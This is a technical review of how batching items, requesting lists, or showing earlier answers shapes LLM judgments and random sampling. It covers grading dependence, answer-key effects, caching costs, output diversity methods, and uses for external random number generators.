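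The calculation changes when a researcher tests whether verdicts are related to something else, such as essay length. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, uses the same formula but replaces r with the product of the two series' autocorrelations. In one example, a text measure and a label for each of 200 conversation turns have autocorrelations of 0.8 and 0.33. Their product is 0.264, so the 200 turns are equivalent to about 116 independent ones. A correlation of 0.15 between the measure and the label looks significant if the turns are treated as independent (p = 0.034), but not after the correction (p = 0.11).

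Shuffling the essays helps because it leaves their lengths with almost no autocorrelation, so the product is close to zero even when the verdicts depend on one another. In Schessl's simulations, the ordinary test also kept roughly its normal false-alarm rate when either series had no autocorrelation.

Verdicts in the same batch may also be related because the model happens to be lenient throughout it. A researcher can allow for this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, as long as it draws whole batches instead of single verdicts. Schessl resampled whole conversations and also applied the correction above, and 30 of 65 associations that had passed an ordinary test were no longer significant. One user supplied 79% of the turns in that data, so the proportion may be very different elsewhere.

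### How an answer key can change a score

Negative recency can raise or lower a model's test score depending on the order of the correct answers. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time when it sees them separately. In a batch, its accuracy falls to 70% when the correct answer is the same as the previous one and rises to 90% when it differs. If a is the alternation rate of the answer key, the model's score is

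0.9a + 0.7(1 − a) = 0.7 + 0.2a.

| Answer key | Alternation rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Written by someone who avoids runs | 60% | 82% |
| Random order | 50% | 80% |
| Mostly grouped by answer | 10% | 72% |

The model has the same knowledge in all three cases. It scores 4 points higher on the first key, and 6 points lower on the last, than another model that scores 78% on every key. A model with carry-over would show the opposite pattern and score highest on the grouped key.

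This example assumes that the model reacts to the previous correct answer. More realistically, it would react to its own previous answer, which is sometimes wrong. If its accuracy is 70% when the correct answer matches its own previous answer and 90% otherwise, it scores about 81% on the first key and about 76% on the last. This distortion is smaller but could still change a ranking.

A random key restores the 80% average here only because the gain and the loss are equal. If the model lost 10 points on repeats and gained 4 on switches, it would score 77% on a random key, while separate calls would still give 80%.

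### Remedies and their costs

Separate calls remove the influence of other items completely, and they needn't cost much more than batching. Many providers offer prefix caching, which means they store their processing of the text that opens a prompt and charge less when a later call begins with the same text. Xie and Alanwar report that the stored part costs a tenth of the normal price or less with Anthropic's models and OpenAI's newer ones.

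Suppose the instructions and examples take 2,300 tokens, about the length of a prompt for four labels in Pipal and colleagues' experiment, and each tweet takes 50. The table shows the cost per tweet in full-price input tokens, counting each stored token as a tenth of a token. It excludes the model's output and the one-time cost of storing the prefix.

| Method | Cost per tweet | Influence of other items |
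|---|---|---|
| Separate calls, no caching | 2,350 | None |
| Separate calls, cached prefix | 280 | None |
| One batch of 25, no caching | 142 | Full |
| One batch of 25, cached prefix | 59 | Full |
| Nine orders of each batch with a majority vote, no caching | 1,278 | Reduced |
| Nine orders of each batch with a majority vote, cached prefix | 533 | Reduced |

Caching cuts the cost of separate calls by 88%, to about twice that of an uncached batch and much less than that of nine votes. To get this saving, the researcher has to put all the shared text, even the final request for an answer, before the item. Some models cache shared text only above a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens, so this prompt would be too short for some of them.

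Providers also sell delayed processing at a discount. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which takes a file of requests and returns the results within 24 hours for half the price. Providers often call this batch processing. Unlike in batch prompting, each request keeps its own context.

Shuffling takes almost no effort and prevents a systematic link between an item's position and its other properties. If essays arrive sorted by school, for example, one school's essays might always follow another's stronger ones. After shuffling, each school gets its share of good and bad positions on average, though a single student can still get a bad position. Shuffling therefore doesn't make individual verdicts reliable. The changes of 11% to 22% on the harm and science tasks occurred between batches that were already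 random.

Voting reduces the influence of neighbouring items less than the number of extra grading runs suggests. Xie and Alanwar had the five smaller models grade each batch in nine random orders and took the majority verdict on each item. They then counted how many verdicts still changed when the same item appeared in two batches with different neighbours.

| Orders per batch | Share of the original changes that remained |
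|---|---|
| 3 | 71% to 76% |
| 5 | 60% to 69% |
| 9 | 52% to 60% |

A majority vote over reordered batches can leave some of the changes in place. One reason is that reordering a batch never changes which items are in it. Another is that the vote treats a narrow decision the same as a clear one. According to the paper's statistical model, nine votes would leave 42% to 45% of the changes even if the choice of neighbours had no effect of its own.

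Taking a majority vote over batches with different neighbours doesn't recover the verdicts from separate calls. Verdicts from a single batch differed from the separate verdicts on 16.0% of items on average, and the majority vote over fifteen random batches still differed on 12.6%. Batching therefore adds noise and also shifts some verdicts consistently.

Those shifts aren't always errors. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, when an item's majority verdict across fifteen batches differed from its separate verdict, the majority verdict matched the human label more often.

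Smaller batches help only a little. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions on the harm and science tasks differed from the verdicts on the same items judged separately, compared with 12% to 23% with fifty.

Someone who runs an open-weight model can also block attention between items, so that the model computes each verdict from only the shared instructions and one item. If the token numbering also doesn't depend on the item's place in the batch, the verdicts from a single request are as independent as those from separate calls.

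Before choosing a method, a researcher can test a sample of a few hundred items. Grading each item alone, and then in batches under two different random divisions, would show how many decisions depend on the batch. Repeating one division with the item labels renamed would show how many decisions change for trivial reasons. None of these tests requires human grades. For a task like the star ratings, ordinary batches may be good enough.

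### When answers should inform one another

Separability is the wrong goal when one item contains useful information about another. A panel choosing the best ten of thirty applications has to compare them. Other items can also clarify vague categories. In Pipal and colleagues' experiment, several models sorted tweets into six topics more accurately in larger batches, perhaps because the other tweets helped show the boundaries between topics.

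Simulated surveys are another case. A researcher may want to predict how a particular person would answer questions they haven't been asked, given their age, education and some of their real answers. One person's answers are correlated. For example, someone's view of the importance of religion helps predict their view of same-sex marriage. If each question gets a separate call, the model can't use one prediction to improve the next.

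In *SCBO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped similar questions for the same respondent into one prompt and put the questions they expected to be easier first. They tested four models on four large surveys, with three limits on the number of real answers supplied per question. Accuracy improved in 46 of the 48 combinations, and the prompts used about 58% fewer tokens per question on average. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on the World Values Survey, with one real answer supplied per question, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 55.1%.

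In tests on the World Values Survey, accuracy fell when the researchers put the questions and the supplied answers in random order, and it fell most when they grouped questions at random.

These results don't show how much the model gained from its own earlier predictions, because batching also let each question draw on the real answers supplied for the others. With eight questions and one real answer for each, every prediction could use up to eight real answers instead of one. That alone could have raised accuracy, and random grouping would have made the shared answers less relevant. To isolate the benefit of earlier predictions, an experimenter could ask each question in a separate call that includes all the real answers from the batch.

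## Drawing varied samples from one context

Someone who needs a hundred invented survey respondents or test questions also has to choose between making separate calls and asking for one long list. Separate calls give independent answers that may be almost all the same, while a list usually gives more variety, but its items are not independent.

### One flip at a time or twenty in a list

If a model answers "heads" 95% of the time when asked for a single coin flip, twenty separate calls will produce 19 heads on average.

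Suppose the same model writes twenty flips in one reply. It still begins with heads 95% of the time, but it switches sides on 71% of the later flips, about the rate in most of the models that Van Koevering and Kleinberg tested. Because of this switching, the list averages 10.3 heads, which hides the skew in the first flip.

| Source of twenty flips | Average number of heads | Standard deviation | Chance of 14 or more flips on one side |
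|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | 19 | 0.97 | Almost 100% |
| One list | 10.3 | 1.43 | 1.5% |
| Fair coin | 10 | 2.24 | 11.5% |

The lists average nearly the right number of heads, but that number varies too little from list to list. In a thousand lists, a fair coin would produce about 115 with at least 14 heads or at least 14 tails, while this model would produce about 15. Counting the heads across all the lists combined would not reveal the problem.

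### Yes or no, in separate calls and in lists

Vidler and Walsh asked three models for the lists of 100 yes-or-no answers described earlier, and also made 100 separate calls to each model for each prompt at temperature 1.

| Model | Prompt | "Yes" in separate calls | "Yes" in lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | "yes or no" | 32% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | "Answer randomly, yes or no" | 43% | 53.4% |
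| GPT-4 | "yes or no" | 99% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4 | "Answer randomly, yes or no" | 98% | 53.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | "yes or no" | 87 "yes", 0 "no" | 49.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | "Answer randomly, yes or no" | 98% | 49.8% |

Among the separate calls, only GPT-4o mini's answers to the "randomly" prompt were statistically consistent with an even split. Varying the temperature from 0.5 to 2 did not remove the skew in the other two models, which still answered "yes" 73% to 100% of the time. The skew also does not match ordinary web text. In full pages from Common Crawl, a large web archive, "yes" made up only about 20% of the occurrences of "yes" and "no".

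Vidler and Walsh report that GPT-4o mini's answers in separate calls depended on one another, with test statistics of 21.9 and 36.2 against a threshold of 3.84. This would be surprising, because a separate call contains no trace of the previous answer. The statistics seem to come from an arithmetic error, since the paper's own counts are close to what would be expected from independent answers. With the plain prompt, another "yes" followed 9 of 32 "yes" answers, and about 10 would be expected. With the "randomly" prompt, it followed 20 of 42, and about 18 would be expected.

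The usual chi-square formula gives 0.22 and 0.37 for these counts, far below the threshold. The published figures are 99 times as large, probably because they were mistakenly multiplied by 99, the number of neighbouring pairs in a series of 100 answers. A retest in the same paper also found no significant dependence in any of 14 GPT-4o mini series covering seven temperatures and both prompts.

The paper also treats the near-constant "yes" of the other two models as dependence, although a skewed rate alone would produce it.

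Items within the lists did depend on one another, though many lists were too short for this to be detected in each one alone. With the "randomly" prompt, 80% of lists passed a test of independence, compared with 37% with the plain prompt.

The lists were also too similar to one another. The most lopsided of the 60 had a 57–43 split, whereas about eight in 60 fair lists would be more lopsided. The published averages imply that the number of "yes" answers had a standard deviation of about 2 across lists from the same model and prompt, compared with 5 for fair flips. Dependence between neighbouring answers would lower it only to about 3, so the models may also have balanced their answers over longer stretches.

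Vidler and Walsh tested for negative recency by measuring how often each series switched after runs of one to five identical answers and comparing that rate with a truly random series. GPT-4o mini's separate answers mostly matched the random series. Its lists mostly differed, except in some comparisons after runs of four or five. Such runs are rare in lists that alternate often, so the test had little chance of detecting a difference there.

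GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also failed the test in separate calls. A model that nearly always answers "yes" rarely switches, so this failure reflects its skew toward "yes" rather than negative recency.

### The same trade in newer models

Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast in eleven newer models. They collected 1,000 values from each model in a single list and another 1,000 from separate calls. With separate calls, ten of the models failed on all fifteen distributions. For a coin that should give a 1 on 70% of flips, eight models missed the target by 27 to 32 percentage points, about as far as a model that always wrote 1 would. In lists, the largest error was 16 points. But the two models tested at several list lengths drifted further from the target when lists were longer than 1,000 values.

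*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* compared several ways of showing Gemini 2.5 Pro its earlier answers. When each new call included all the digits drawn so far, the digits were fairly evenly distributed, but each tended to differ from the previous ten. When the call included only the last digit, the model jumped between low digits and 7. When it generated 1,024 digits in a single reply, it sometimes repeated the same pattern every ten digits, which made the sequence completely predictable despite perfectly even digit frequencies. The first digit of each list was also skewed, like the first flip in the example above.

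The two methods sometimes err in opposite directions. When Bergqvist and colleagues also requested slot-machine spins one at a time, most prompts produced almost no wins. The slot-machine prompts that asked for many spins in one reply produced hundreds, far more than chance would.

### Showing a model its earlier answers

Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (*B-score*, 2025) asked eight models the same question 30 times, either in separate calls or in one conversation that kept the earlier answers. They used 36 multiple-choice questions on nine topics and shuffled the options each time. GPT-4o picked 7 as its random digit in 70% of separate calls, but in one conversation it picked each digit about 10% of the time.

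The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the answer that was most common in separate calls, averaged over the questions of each type.

| Type of question | Example | Separate calls | One conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Generate a random digit | 77% | 29% |
| Preference | Which digit do you prefer? | 89% | 68% |
| Hard fact | What is the 50th decimal digit of pi? | 68% | 39% |
| Easy fact | Which digit is the only even prime? | High | Almost unchanged |

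The B-score of an answer is its share in separate calls minus its share in the conversation. For the digit 7, it is about 0.6. Vo and colleagues take a high score as a sign of bias and a score near zero as a sign of a real preference, a correct answer or an unbiased choice. They conclude that models can "de-bias" themselves when they have access to their earlier answers.

Avoiding repeats would produce the same result. A model that cycles through the ten digits uses each one 10% of the time without choosing any of them at random. A user who repeats a question in a conversation also usually wants a different answer, which gives the model a reason to change it. But the models kept repeating correct answers to easy questions and often repeated their preferences. A B-score therefore measures how much an answer changes under repeated questioning, and the change may or may not be due to bias.

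Vo and colleagues also used the B-score to decide which answers to accept as correct. They report an average improvement of 9.3 percentage points on their own questions, and give both 2.9 and 4.8 points for standard benchmarks. Most of the benchmark improvement came from adding the score to the model's stated confidence, which was a poor guide alone. For GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 68.0% to 76.5%. Adding the score to the answer's frequency in separate calls raised accuracy only from 81.2% to 81.5%, so the extra conversation needed to compute the score made almost no difference there.

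### Asking for several answers with probabilities

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed asking a model for several answers and a probability for each, with a prompt such as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". They argue that instruction tuning pushes a model towards its most typical answer, which is a stock joke when the prompt asks for one joke but has to include different jokes when the prompt asks for a range.

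With 30 answers per prompt, generated five per call, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as requesting one answer at a time. Diversity was the average difference in meaning between pairs of answers. People also rated pairs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per call | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
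| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list accounts for 93% of the improvement, so the probabilities add little. For stories, it accounts for almost none.

Other studies also found that answers were more diverse when they shared one context. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues report that asking for a list, or including the earlier candidates in each new request, produced more diversity than sampling in parallel. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested 18 open-weight models and found that requesting all the answers in one prompt gave the most diverse set.

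Verbalized sampling isn't a reliable way to sample at random, even though the model states probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the average probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a large training corpus. They covered a sensible range of answers but were neither equal across states nor proportional to population.

### Adding variety between contexts

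Separate calls eventually stop producing many new answers. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3's number of distinct answers grew more and more slowly as the number of samples increased from 1 to 200. New answers kept coming for longer when the model's reasoning language was chosen at random from about a hundred before each call.

Lists have a similar limit. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* reports that methods that diversify a small set of answers start to produce repeated answers in long searches.

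Choosing among several models for each question can also help. Liu and colleagues scored sets of 50 answers by adding up the quality of the distinct ones and dividing by the highest possible total. On one set of real user questions, the best single model scored 23.8%. Choosing the best of the 18 models for each question would have raised the score to 33.0%, but a user wouldn't know in advance which model was best. A program trained to predict the best model reached 26.3%.

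A program can also create negative dependence after the model has written its answers. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) first collects a pool of independent answers and represents the meaning of each one as a direction in space. It then picks a set at random, favouring answers that are both good and different. For two answers with qualities q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, the chance of picking the pair is proportional to

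q₁ × q₂ × (1 − s²).

At equal quality, a pair of answers with a similarity of 0.2 is about five times as likely to be chosen as a pair with a similarity of 0.9, and two identical answers are never chosen together. The method improved the balance between quality and diversity in open-ended writing. In mathematics, it made the solutions more varied but barely changed the chance that at least one was correct. The method can only choose from the pool, so it can't add an idea that the separate calls never produced.

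*Lost in the Request* (2026) combined several of these methods to reword requests to an email agent. When the researchers asked for one rewrite at a time, the model kept using the same stock opening. They therefore deliberately created negative recency by asking for six rewrites in one call, each with a different framing, and having the program favour candidates whose opening words it had used least so far.

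### When negative dependence helps

Avoiding repeats is useful when the aim is to cover many possibilities. Fifty independent draws, with every US state equally likely, would include about 32 different states on average, while a list of fifty without repeats includes them all. Avoiding repeats also helps in brainstorming and in writing software tests, where a duplicate adds little.

Requesting several questions together can also improve synthetic training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models write sets of 1,000 maths questions, then trained three small models on each set. Average accuracy on three maths benchmarks was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% after training on questions requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with questions from plain lists and 36.1% with questions from verbalized sampling. Variety is probably part of the reason, though the questions may also have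 differed in quality.

### When it does harm

A simulated population should repeat values about as often as a real one does. In a group of 23 people, the chance that at least two share a birthday is about 51%. A model that avoids repeating dates would almost never produce a shared birthday, although each date alone might look plausible. When a model generates survey responses as a list, the results can also vary too little from one simulated sample to the next, so a researcher would underestimate the uncertainty in a real survey.

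Separate calls, by contrast, produce too little variation. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to describe people whose heights should have had a standard deviation of 10 cm, but the actual standard deviations ranged from 0.9 to 5.6 cm. The instructions also set a nearly even split between men and women, but GPT-4o described men 75% of the time and Llama 4 described women 97% of the time.

Predictable assignment can bias a medical trial. The models that Van Koevering and Kleinberg tested switched between treatment and control from one patient to the next 66% to 80% of the time. A doctor who knew the last assignment could guess the next one correctly just as often by predicting a switch. The doctor might then wait to enrol a sicker patient until treatment seemed likely, and the two groups would differ before treatment began.

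In games, an opponent can exploit both a skew toward one move and negative recency. The presentation of *SimpleStrat*, a method for diversifying answers, gives the example of a model that chose rock in 99 of 100 games of rock paper scissors. An opponent who always played paper would win nearly every time.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* tested a security version of this problem, in which a model inspects one of four servers and an attacker chooses one to attack. If the model inspects each server with equal probability, an attack succeeds 75% of the time. In separate calls, three Gemini models chose so unevenly that an attacker who knew their tendencies could succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time.

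A list could spread inspections evenly across the servers and still leave them exposed. If the model never inspected the same server twice in a row, an attacker could always succeed by choosing the server the model had just inspected.

Dependence between answers also interferes with estimates of a model's uncertainty. Researchers often ask a model the same question many times and measure its confidence by how often the answers agree. In the B-score experiment, the share of GPT-4o's most common answer to hard questions fell from 68% in separate calls to 39% in a conversation, although the model was the same. Carry-over could be just as misleading by raising agreement. Separate calls avoid both effects, but a model can still give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

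### When to use an outside random number generator

If the possible answers and their probabilities are known, a program should make the random choice rather than the model. Zhao and colleagues asked models to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answer equally likely to be A, B, C or D. GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at C 54.6% of the time and at A 4.5% of the time. A program can avoid this by shuffling the options after the model writes them.

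For a simulated population, the program can draw each person's age, sex and height from real statistics and ask the model to write a matching description of each person in a separate call. The model may still make any trait the program doesn't specify too typical.

If the possible answers aren't known in advance, the model can propose several and a program can choose among them. Zhang and colleagues used this method to simulate people deciding whether to donate to charity. In one version, the model wrote five possible replies at each turn and gave a probability for each, and the program used those probabilities to pick one. The simulated donations were closer to those of real people than when the model wrote a single reply.

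A program can also put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and ask the model to convert it into an answer. To choose among seven colours, the model divides the range into seven equal parts and picks the colour whose part contains the number. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters produced evenly distributed digits this way, but only those with at least 8 billion produced values that followed a bell curve.

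Letting the model run its own code is not always reliable. Gemini models wrote correct code for drawing a random number, but the system that ran it appeared to start from the same seed in every call, so the code kept returning the same number. Telling the models to seed the generator from the current time fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction. Calls made at almost the same moment could still produce biased results, and seeds the models chose themselves were also skewed. The researchers suggest giving models access to a generator that keeps its state between calls.
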